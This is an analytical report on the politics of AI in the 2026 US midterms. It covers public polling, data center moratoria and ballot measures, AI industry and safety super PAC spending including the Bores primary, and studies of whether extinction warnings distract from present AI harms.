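Polls suggest that the public formed an opinion of AI before politicians took sides, the reverse of the sequence Carmines and Stimson described. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens conducted between 17 February and 20 March, when AI was still a tiny part of what Democrats wrote to donors. Seventeen percent expected AI to be good for the country over the next ten years, and 42 percent expected it to be bad. Sixty-five percent said the government had done too little to regulate it, and 8 percent said it had done too much.

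Regulation had the support of 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans. Even among people who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43 percent thought the government had done too little. In a separate Quinnipiac poll cited by Straight Arrow News, 74 percent said the government wasn't doing enough. In an Ipsos poll, according to Wilkins, 63 percent of Republicans wanted a stronger government role in keeping AI companies from harming Americans.

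These numbers show that politicians already had an audience, but not that the audience cared very much. Fifty-seven percent of the Annenberg respondents expected AI to help medical research, which is one reason to describe the mood as distrust of how companies and governments handle AI rather than only fear of the technology.

Voters had weaker views about which party to trust on AI, and the older theory fits better here. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 24 percent answered "about the same", the highest share for any area. Democrats and Republicans still disagreed by 65 points on whether she would have done better, but this was the narrowest gap of the eight. By late October Democrats led on the issue in Tomorrow Together's polls, and a September YouGov poll that Mills and Curi cite also found that likely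 voters trusted them more on AI. Because the questions differed, we can't tell how much opinion moved. Still, it is plausible that the public became uneasy about AI first and that politicians then helped it decide which party was on its side.

### Data centers

The record of who moved first is clearer on data centers, because the actions of councils and candidates are dated. On 16 December 2025, Sanders endorsed a national moratorium on building them. *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) reported that he was probably the first member of Congress to do so. More than 200 environmental groups had called for a halt about a week earlier, and many towns had acted before him. In a January 2026 petition email, the progressive group Demand Progress (2026) said that Sanders had "joined local communities" and that towns and counties in at least fourteen states already had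 their own bans.

When Denver announced a moratorium on data center construction in February 2026, Bernie Sanders said in his Senate office's *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that people had considered his own proposal "radical, fringe and Luddite" only a few months before. He gave local officials some of the credit for the change, saying that Denver's mayor was following city councils and state officials around the country.

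Sanders added a larger set of dangers. He began with land, water and electricity, then predicted that AI would eliminate "tens of millions" of jobs, and ended with experts' fear that AI could escape human control. The statement gives no source for the number of jobs. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a national moratorium. The announcement from his Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called it a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". Residents worried about electricity prices and people worried about extinction could both support the bill. It had little chance of passing, as Daly noted at the time in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, but it gave advocacy groups something to organize around.

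They also used it to raise money. In June MoveOn (2026) emailed supporters that communities were leading the fight, urged them to help take it to the national stage by passing the moratorium bill, and asked for $9. Unlike MoveOn's July petition email, this one stayed on the same subject when it asked for money. This cause may have been easier to raise money for because supporters could see what they were being asked to stop.

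Some of the groups' claims were less well supported than the local complaints. Demand Progress wrote that residents near data centers "saw utility costs rise 267%" in five years, which would mean their bills had nearly quadrupled. The Bloomberg article it cited gave 267 percent as the upper end of the rise in wholesale prices, which utilities pay, not household bills. Data centers can still raise household bills by a smaller amount.

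Several Democratic candidates had also campaigned on the subject before Sanders's endorsement. In the off-year elections of November 2025, they promised to make companies pay for more of the power their data centers use. According to Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, they had started from the cost of living and "found more anti-AI sentiment below the surface". By this account, the candidates did not create that sentiment.

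### Bannon and the right

Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, comes closer to leading voters on AI. Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) reports that by June 2025 he was warning listeners of his *War Room* podcast about AI in religious terms, calling Dario Amodei, Musk and Altman horsemen of the apocalypse. This was six months before Sanders called for a moratorium, and Bannon was warning about machines that improve themselves beyond control, not about electricity bills. Few voters were asking for that warning, although Joe Allen, the podcast's correspondent, had spent years telling its audience that technology companies wanted to merge humans with machines.

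In May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies sent the president a letter asking him to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI systems before release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that a conservative group called Humans First organized the letter. Allen had left *War Room* to help start the group.

Humans First also had roots outside the right. When it held a town hall in New York in March, the organizers who spoke had backgrounds in left-wing politics, and the audience seemed to lean liberal. An organizer told Spitfire News that the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement, had incubated the group before it became independent. So on the right, too, the fear of losing control of AI reached voters partly through people who had worried about it for years and went looking for new audiences,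 and Bannon provided one.

Bannon in his letter and Hawley in his interviews asked for policy and support, not money. This is evidence that Republicans saw a political use for AI, but not that warnings about AI raise donations on the right.

### Forty of forty-one

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and the side that wanted restrictions won 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio held 21 of the votes. In Edgewater, Florida, voters wrote a ban into the city charter. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centers. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) attributes the results to worries about electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction.

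Voters in Piqua, Ohio, a city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project. The recall will probably have a more lasting effect on other local officials than any poll.

The score exaggerates how united the country is, because these weren't 41 typical places. A measure usually gets on the ballot where people are already organized against a project or where officials expect voters to want limits. Harwood also shows that voters don't approve every restriction. National polls are a better guide to opinion, but they are hard to compare. In the Annenberg survey, 49 percent opposed new data centers in their area, 21 percent supported them and 30 percent were neutral. Eight months later, 76 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll that Stanciuc cites opposed one in their community. Most of that 27-point difference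 would disappear if the exit poll offered no neutral answer, because 70 percent of Annenberg's respondents who took a side were opposed.

The exit poll also found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That is surprisingly high for a subject that ranked low among issues earlier in the year. Some of the rise is probably real, after a summer and autumn of frightening news. But the question didn't ask people to weigh AI against inflation or health care, so it doesn't measure how important AI was to them relative to other issues.

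The governor's races are weak evidence of the same pattern. Democrats who had campaigned against the data center boom won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising a moratorium until the state passed new laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Abbott had presided over the boom, but on 21 September, six weeks before the vote, he followed her by ordering the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits. However, the party that doesn't hold the presidency usually does well in midterms, so Democrats might have won some of these races whatever they had said about data centers.

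Opponents of data centers in Texas had also connected them to the anger at the rich that runs through Hall's emails. James Talarico, who won the Senate race there, wanted to end a data center sales tax exemption with a projected cost approaching $3.3 billion, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Matthew Rodriguez, an organizer in El Paso, told Ruddock that people in rural counties understood that officials who said they had no money for schools were "also giving billions to data centers". The oligarchy theme in Democrats' emails already fit this local grievance about money.

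Ten days after the election, ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported that a Democratic group had begun looking for ways to address voters' concerns about AI before the 2028 presidential race. Voters in Ohio had already acted on those concerns.

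## Who gave money over AI in the 2026 midterms, and what it bought

Voters passed 40 local measures to restrict data centers on 3 November, but the AI industry's largest donors had spent their money on candidates for Congress. Most of it went through two networks of super PACs. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules, and Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each side warned the public about the other's money.

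### Two networks and their donors

Leading the Future raised its money from very few people. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found in federal filings that Greg and Anna Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave a total of $125 million. The two founders gave $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*. The main super PAC passes most of what it spends to other groups, including $20 million to Think Big, which is aimed at Democrats, and $20 million to American Mission, which is aimed at Republicans.

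Koltai does not list OpenAI among the donors, although opponents often call the network OpenAI's. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave as a private citizen. Sam Altman said in October 2026 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

On the other side, the nonprofit Public First Action raises money and passes some of it to three super PACs. By late October it had given them $24.3 million. Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats, got $15.4 million; Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans, got $7.9 million; and the bipartisan Public First PAC got $1 million.

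Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and had given a total of $40 million by the autumn. Anthropic, too, pointed to the other side's money as a reason to give. In its February announcement, quoted by WYSU (2026), the company warned that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations" opposed to more regulation. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its gifts on elections. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the Public First network.

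If Anthropic's condition held, someone else paid for the $24.3 million. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, said the group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic's first gift, which would be enough to cover that sum (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi 2026, *OpenAI’s backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*). But Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, so the public can't confirm his claim.

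Leading the Future is more open about its donors but less so about its spending. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to the Intercept's request for comment.

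The two networks disagree less about policy than their fights suggest. Both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online, according to the CNBC article reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. They disagree most about who should make the rules. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Public First Action wants states to keep their authority over AI, along with legal protection for whistleblowers and disclosure by companies that build advanced systems. Leading the Future says separate state laws would stifle innovation.

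### An appeal to people who fear AI

Alex Bores entered the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district on 20 October 2025. The district covers some of the richest parts of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the primary decides the seat. Bores had written the RAISE Act, which makes large AI companies report on their safeguards against catastrophes.

That day Eric Neyman, who was organizing a group to rank political donations by their effect on the long-term future, asked readers worried about AI to give Bores $7,000, the legal maximum for the primary and general election together. Neyman thought Bores had only a 20 percent chance of winning. If Bores lost the primary, the campaign would have to return the half meant for the general election, but that money would still have helped by making its early totals look stronger.

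Neyman wanted the money on the first day because campaigns announce their first-day totals, and unions and politicians prefer to endorse someone who looks able to win. He apologized for rushing people and told anyone who couldn't judge the case in time to wait. He also published his calculation of what a donation would do.

The calculation begins with the chance that extra votes would matter. In the simplest version, the winner's margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 30 percentage points, so the chance of a margin under one point is 1 in 30. Bores is one of three main candidates, so he has a two-thirds chance of being in the top two. If he is, he has a one-half chance of being behind, which is the only case where money could change the result. Multiplying these chances gives 1 in 90.

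A slightly more elaborate model gave Neyman a 1.6 percent chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes. He guessed that each extra vote would cost $300, that first-day money was worth 2.5 times as much as later money, and that 10 percent of the benefit would disappear because donations to Bores would provoke more spending against him:

cost of one extra percentage point of winning = (1,000 × $300) ÷ 1.6 ÷ 2.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $83,000

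Neyman rounded this to $85,000. Another effective altruist rebuilt the model with ranges instead of single numbers and accepted nearly all its steps, including the two-thirds and the one-half. The critic thought the 10 percent discount was too low but kept it for lack of evidence for a better number. The rebuilt model's middle estimates ran from $36,000 to $380,000, compared with Neyman's $40,000 to $170,000. Most of the uncertainty came from the cost of a vote.

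In December, Neyman wrote that a donation to Bores that month would do about 25 times as much good as one to a standard AI safety charity, such as the Long-Term Future Fund. For donors who cared only about preventing an AI takeover, he estimated about 10 times. The higher estimate included the good that a competent and honest congressman might do if AI never took over. He said donations after 31 December would do not much more than half as much good, because the public would not see them until April.

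The critic checked only the chance of winning, which is not enough to support the number 25. To compare a campaign donation with giving to charity, a donor also has to estimate what one new member of Congress would do about AI and how much that would reduce the danger. Neyman had guessed that electing Bores would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by about 1 in 5,000, but no election result could have tested that estimate, and he said it depended heavily on his own views about AI.

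Still, Neyman's appeal was unusually honest for a fundraising message. Its deadline was real, unlike many in campaign emails, and readers could see which numbers were guesses. It also targeted people who could give a lot. One commenter calculated that about 143 maximum gifts would raise $1 million. It would take about 37,000 gifts of $27, the amount Bernie Sanders asks for.

Some of these donors gave through links that let the campaign know they were concerned about AI safety. When Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53, ran for Congress, Neyman asked donors to use such a link so that Wiener's staff would know why they had given. Bores had a similar link. The ActBlue page *Support Alex Bores* says that he was fighting to "safeguard our democracy and promote AI safety".

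Federal filings combine small gifts into one total, which can show how much a campaign depends on small donors but not whether those donors feared AI, resented a super PAC or liked the candidate.

### The attack on Bores

When Leading the Future made Bores its first target in November 2025, he used the attack to raise money. NOTUS quotes him saying the network's backers want "unbridled control" over American workers. A description on the donor-tracking site LittleSis says he "embraced his role as a villain" of the super PAC.

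Bores's supporters used it too. *Consider supporting Alex Bores* told effective altruists that the industry was "trying to crush him, utterly" and had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The Texas Tribune puts the network's receipts through the end of that year at just over $50 million, so the larger figure probably included pledges. Both sides had a reason to prefer the larger figure, since Bores's supporters wanted their opponent to look frightening and the network wanted to frighten other politicians. Americans for Financial Reform's *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections* notes that crypto and AI super PACs often boast to the media about how much they have.

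Chris Larsen, a billionaire who made his fortune in cryptocurrency and has invested in Anthropic, is the clearest case of a donor whom the attack moved to give. He pledged about $3.5 million to help Bores and told Brown and colleagues that his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates". Public First also began as a response to Leading the Future. The threat of big money thus brought in more big money, and this effect is easier to document than the effect on people who gave $27.

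Published totals for the race vary widely, partly because spending grew quickly toward the end. Guardrails Alliance (2026), an advocacy site, reports filings through May, and The Verge (2026) reports a total from just before the vote.

| When | Against Bores | For Bores | Together | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | $1.4 million | Not given | Not given | LittleSis |
| Through May | $2.86 million | $4.16 million | $7.02 million | Guardrails Alliance |
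| 17 June | $7.6 million | Over $10 million | Over $17.6 million | Brown and colleagues |
| Just before the vote | Not given | Not given | $27.83 million | The Verge |
| Final, reported in October | Not given | Not given | $21.3 million | Sledge |
| Final, reported in November | Over $8.1 million | About $15 million | About $23 million | Stan |

The last three rows differ mainly in whose money they include. Sledge counts only the two networks. Stan attributes the whole $15 million for Bores to Public First, but a week before the vote Brown and colleagues attributed only about $6 million of the $10 million to Public First's own committee, so Stan's figure may include allies' money. The Verge counts the tech industry as a whole.

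Figures from Molly White, a writer who tracks crypto and AI money, fit the Verge's total. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) gives a combined $105.6 million for this primary and the Senate races in Ohio and Nebraska. Subtracting the $64.2 million spent in Ohio and the crypto industry's $13.5 million in Nebraska leaves about $28 million for the primary.

Since at least May, groups supporting Bores had outspent those attacking him in every count that separates the two. The appeal portraying him as the victim of overwhelming AI money was fair in November 2025, but by June 2026 most AI money was supporting him.

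Josh Vlasto, one of the leaders of Leading the Future, attacked Bores by saying that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions to send him to Congress. Jack Schlossberg, another candidate, told Bores at a debate that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores answered that the fight was between ideologies, not companies. Voters could dislike either company's involvement without having an opinion on AI, so both sides were appealing to the same fear that rich people buy elections.

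On 23 June, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could claim a win, but Lasher had supported the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety. Before the vote, Carson had said that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "We win either way."

Lasher had other advantages. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, favored him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had promised to spend $5 million supporting him. This makes it hard to tell what effect the ads against Bores had. Some people think they helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in the single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, also argued that Bores gained from the attack.

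That argument is plausible, but the polls don't establish it. The attack began within weeks of Bores entering the race, when many voters had probably never heard of him, and a serious candidate usually gains support as people learn who he is. He also had about $15 million in outside support. Nobody knows how he would have done without the attack or the outside money.

In April, Neyman calculated that another $3,500 would raise Bores's chance of winning by about 0.01 percentage points, about a quarter of what the same gift would have done on the first day. Bores had raised more than Neyman expected and outside groups had spent far more, so each additional ad would matter less. In October, Neyman had imagined that a super PAC drawn into the race might spend around $2 million, but Leading the Future spent four times that. The difference shows how little anyone could know on the first day, though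 it doesn't refute the 10 percent discount, which covered only the spending that extra donations would provoke.

Leading the Future's money may have bought a warning to other candidates. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White said that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) doubted that the result would make future candidates back away from AI safety. By September, though, strategists were telling some Democrats in close races not to mention AI regulation.

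### Advertisements that left out AI

The first ad against Bores attacked his AI bill. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) reports that he had expected the network to avoid the subject because "they're in the wrong" on it, and judges that his prediction mostly held after that ad.

Elsewhere, the networks rarely mentioned AI, according to Koltai's review of more than 300 online video ad campaigns. In Utah, Think Big said voters could trust Ben McAdams, a Democrat, because he had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement. In Texas, American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future's donors paid for both ads. Public First's committees also supported candidates from both parties in Texas, the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred, with ads that suited each party's view of Trump. None of these four ads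 mentioned AI.

Koltai looked only at online video, but the Texas Tribune, whose examples included television ads, found that most of the AI super PACs' ads did not explicitly mention AI. A report reposted by News Times (2026) joked that the text was so generic it "almost seems to have been created by artificial intelligence".

Most voters distrusted AI, so Leading the Future had a simple reason to avoid the subject. Public First avoided it too, even though it was on the popular side of the issue. Carson told NBC News that AI "isn't the first thing on every voter's mind" and that people worry more about the cost of living and corruption, concerns he called inseparable from AI. AI had also ranked low among voters' priorities in Blue Rose Research's survey.

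As a result, people who gave to Public First because they feared AI often paid for ads about other topics. That can be a reasonable way to elect a useful ally, but it means much of the money raised by warnings about AI did not spread those warnings. This weakens the idea that the networks' spending explains the public's fear.

Fear of China appeared more often than fear of AI in the networks' Texas campaigns. Gober's ad praised technology investment that would help "defeat China". Jace Yarbrough, another Republican backed by American Mission, said that restrictions on energy would give China an advantage in the AI race. On the Public First side, Allred, the Democrat it backed, also cited competition with China in supporting export controls on chips, and De La Cruz wanted to strengthen those controls.

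The same fear therefore supported opposite policies, and donors couldn't always tell which policy their money would support. Defending Our Values spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, a Houston-area Republican who wanted uniform national rules and hoped to write President Trump's AI framework into law. That framework asks Congress to override state AI laws deemed too burdensome, while Public First Action lists preserving state authority among its priorities. Its allies may have valued Mealer's support for safeguards, but her position on state laws was closer to Leading the Future's.

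### Where the money went

Across 35 elections by late June, the side that wanted more AI regulation had spent nearly $28 million and the industry's side had spent $22 million. Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return, though some candidates supported by the industry's side won their primaries. In Illinois, according to Guardrails Alliance, AI super PACs spent $1.14 million for Melissa Bean, who won, and $1.43 million for Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost.

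White's final count before the election was $79 million across 68 seats, of which $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. White seems to count an attack on one Democrat in a primary as help for the others, so the fight over Bores would account for more than 40 percent of the Democratic total. The split therefore doesn't mean that AI donors favored Democrats in November.

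The two networks spent much less after the primaries. Sledge found that they spent $50.7 million on the primaries, and The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) put their general election spending at $8.5 million by late October. Only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

That percentage depends on what counts as contested. Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. That alone would be about 8 percent of the two networks' $59.2 million. The Intercept must have left out some of that money, perhaps because forecasters still expected Graham to win or because some of it was spent during the primary or after The Intercept did its count. Whatever the exact share, most of the general election money went to candidates who were likely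 to win anyway.

Spending on safe seats can still be useful to a donor. Matt Sledge said on the Intercept's podcast that the goal might be "to buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop a bill. Safe seats also raise a donor's win rate, which looks impressive. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the crypto network Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 percent but won only 10 of 18 competitive races.

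### The November results

Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, thought the money Graham received reflected an industry "desperate to maintain allies" more than any special enthusiasm on her part. According to Fortune's tally of the closest races, reported by Stan, most Republicans backed by either network lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its victory was smaller than that suggests, because it had backed some of the losing Republicans.

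White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But crypto groups supplied about two-thirds of the $250 million, including $64 million in the Ohio Senate race, so these losses are weak evidence about the effect of AI money.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from AI skeptic to booster. It found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters, and concluded that lawmakers most in favor of AI were the most likely to lose. The numbers don't support that conclusion. To test it, Newsweek would have to compare how often boosters and other Republicans lost in similarly competitive districts. If most Republicans in close races were boosters, most of the losers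 would be boosters even if nobody voted on AI.

The article also says that two of the five defeated Republican senators had booster scores, "or 60 percent", but two of five is 40 percent. It reaches three only by adding Graham, whom it counts because of her donors.

Voters had reasons besides AI to reject Republicans, in addition to the usual midterm swing against the president's party. Newsweek lists approval of President Trump, affordability and corruption among the campaign's most discussed topics. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026) says in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers helped shape key races. That may be true, but in South Carolina, Andrews's ads accused Graham of caring more about Trump's data center than about voters' living expenses. A voter could have liked that message because of AI, prices, Trump or all three.

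The super PACs' own results are even weaker evidence about AI messages, since most of their ads did not contain one. If a candidate lost after an ad called him a "MAGA warrior", the loss might reflect voters' views of MAGA rather than of AI. Axios had observed in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone, and the November results don't show otherwise. A better test would randomly assign similar areas to receive an ad about AI, an ad about prices or no ad, then compare the votes. The networks had enough money to run this test, but their purpose was to win seats.

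The money may still affect the next Congress. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, told the Texas Tribune that lawmakers will probably listen to an industry that spends so much, and may fear angering it. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, thought the super PACs were mostly electing people who already agreed with them. These new members may have little influence at first, since party control and their committee assignments will matter more than who paid for their ads. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million left.

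## Whether alarm distorts which AI risks get priority

Most of the super PACs' ads left AI out, so they can't have taught voters much about which of its dangers to take most seriously. Foundations, candidates, editors and members of Congress have limited money and time, so they still have to decide which dangers to put first. People focused on AI's present harms and people focused on extinction both think fear leads to bad decisions. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna believe that talk of extinction draws attention away from the people AI already hurts, while Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that smaller problems derailed the effort to keep AI from killing everyone.

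### What would count as distortion

Alarm distorts priorities if it moves them away from what they should be, so anyone who claims distortion needs a standard for judging priorities. The usual standards are expected harm, how experts would rank the risks, and what citizens would choose if they knew more.

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A funder deciding where the next dollar should go needs a slightly different quantity:

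good done by a dollar = harm if it happens × fall in its probability per dollar

AI safety funders expected to give nearly $1.8 billion in 2026. If, for illustration, this money lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save an average of 8,000 of the roughly 8 billion people alive, at $225,000 each. American transport officials value a prevented death at roughly $13 million when they judge safety rules, so by that standard the grants would be well worth the money. If they lowered the chance by only one in a billion, each life saved would cost $225 million, and spending the money on better road crossings would save far more people. The grants would break even if they lowered the chance by about one in 58 million. Nobody can estimate the effect of a grant that precisely, so two people who both care only about expected harm can disagree about whether the same budget is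 worthwhile.

Asking experts doesn't settle which risks should get priority, because someone has to choose the experts. In the survey that campaigners usually cite, AI researchers gave a median 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues write that both experts and the public consider a catastrophe unlikely. Both statements can be true, since a 5 percent chance is low but still very high for an event that severe. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute would consult safety engineers, and Bender and Hanna would presumably want to hear from people like Robert Williams, whom police arrested because of a false facial recognition match.

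The standard for judging whether alarm distorts priorities is what people would choose after hearing the arguments on all sides. The citizens' assemblies that Pull the Plug wants would come closest to showing that, although their organizers would have to decide who speaks. The public's current opinions are easier to measure. When asked without prompting to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, about 9 percent of British adults mention AI and 58 percent mention climate change.

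By any single standard, institutions that rank the same risks in very different orders can't all be right, unless they are dividing up the work. A foundation, for example, may sensibly fund work on risks that voters and candidates neglect. But Huw Price, who with Connelly had criticized *Nature*'s editorial, argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) for a joined-up approach to short-term and long-term risks, partly to avoid inefficient specialization.

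### What happened when people read about extinction

Part of the complaint about crowding out is that individuals who hear about extinction will worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

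Hoes and Gilardi had three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate harms, and a third only about benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style the same across groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times.

Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In the first experiment, they rated only whether AI could cause a harm, and Hoes and Gilardi realized afterward that this single rating might have mixed likelihood with impact. In the last experiment, participants separately rated whether AI could cause a harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how significant it would be.

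In the last experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both about the same, which is odd because the end of humanity should rate higher than biased hiring software. Perhaps people gave high ratings to any serious harm, or didn't picture extinction literally.

These are the effects of the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing:

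| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correction for multiple tests? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
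| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction for multiple tests matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Even if all 69 were false, tests with a 5% false positive rate would produce three or four false positives on average.

Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the complaint about distraction. People who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. The effect didn't reappear in June, when more people took part and each rated every statement instead of one per category. The June figures imply a margin of error from about −0.18 to +0.40, so a small fall is possible, but one as large as May's is very unlikely, at least among Americans. Half of the people in the May experiment were British, and nobody repeated the experiment in Britain.

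Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the 2023 essay questioning whether extinction was an urgent priority, wrote when the article appeared that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He didn't think the argument held for lobbying coalitions either. He thought the AI safety and AI ethics camps had often benefited from each other's work since 2023, although they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

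Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. Her wording allows for several effects that the experiments couldn't detect.

One limit of the study is that participants read five headlines in one sitting, so it did not test the effect of repeated exposure. Someone who has heard about extinction every week since 2023 may have tired of AI as a subject, or may now find a wrongful arrest trivial by comparison.

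Hoes and Gilardi's findings about concern may not apply to donations, because nobody in their experiments had to divide money between causes. Klar and Piston's participants did, and an emotional appeal for one organization raised its share without raising the total. People can become more concerned about two dangers at once while their household's charity budget stays the same. Hoes and Gilardi also measured whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development, but the main article does not report the result.

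The experiments also left out editors' choices about which stories to run. On a real front page, a story about extinction may replace one about Porcha Woodruff's arrest, and readers who never see her story can't worry about it. Hoes and Gilardi compared reading about extinction with reading nothing, so they measured how a story affects its readers, but not which stories it displaces.

Lawmakers' time is similar. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, counts the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether institutions are distracted. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. ControlAI, which briefs lawmakers one at a time, could test part of this by choosing at random whom to brief first, then counting how often each group asks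 about bias, jobs or children over the following months.

### Worry may stretch further than attention

Psychologists call an older version of this complaint the "finite pool of worry", the idea that people can only worry so much, so a new threat leaves less worry for others. The COVID-19 pandemic was a severe test of this idea because nearly everyone acquired a large new worry within weeks. Sisco, Weber and colleagues reported in 2023 that worry about climate change did not shrink as worry about the virus grew. Attention did seem to be limited, since public discussion of climate change declined during the pandemic.

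Hoes and Gilardi's result fits this pattern. If AI resembles climate change, any crowding out would appear in news coverage, searches and official agendas.

Search data give little support to the idea that extinction came to dominate public concern about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 statement and the open letter. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides connected with chatbots. A present harm seems to have prompted interest in regulation when warnings of extinction had not. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about present harms, but anyone can check the search data they cite.

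Interest in the critics' own subjects didn't collapse either. In 2023, people searched for "algorithmic bias" and the AI Now Institute more often after the burst of extinction warnings that spring than in the months before it, while searches for Bender and autonomous weapons fell. General interest in AI may have raised some of these numbers, and searches measure readers' interest rather than newspaper coverage.

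Even the level of concern about catastrophe is uncertain. The LessWrong post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic Foundation survey in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. A few months earlier, Trippenbach and Scala, who work for the same foundation, described it as steady at around 60 percent. The questions probably differed. If the 36 percent figure is right, extinction talk was losing its audience before the events of 2026, so it is unlikely to have drawn attention away from other AI risks.

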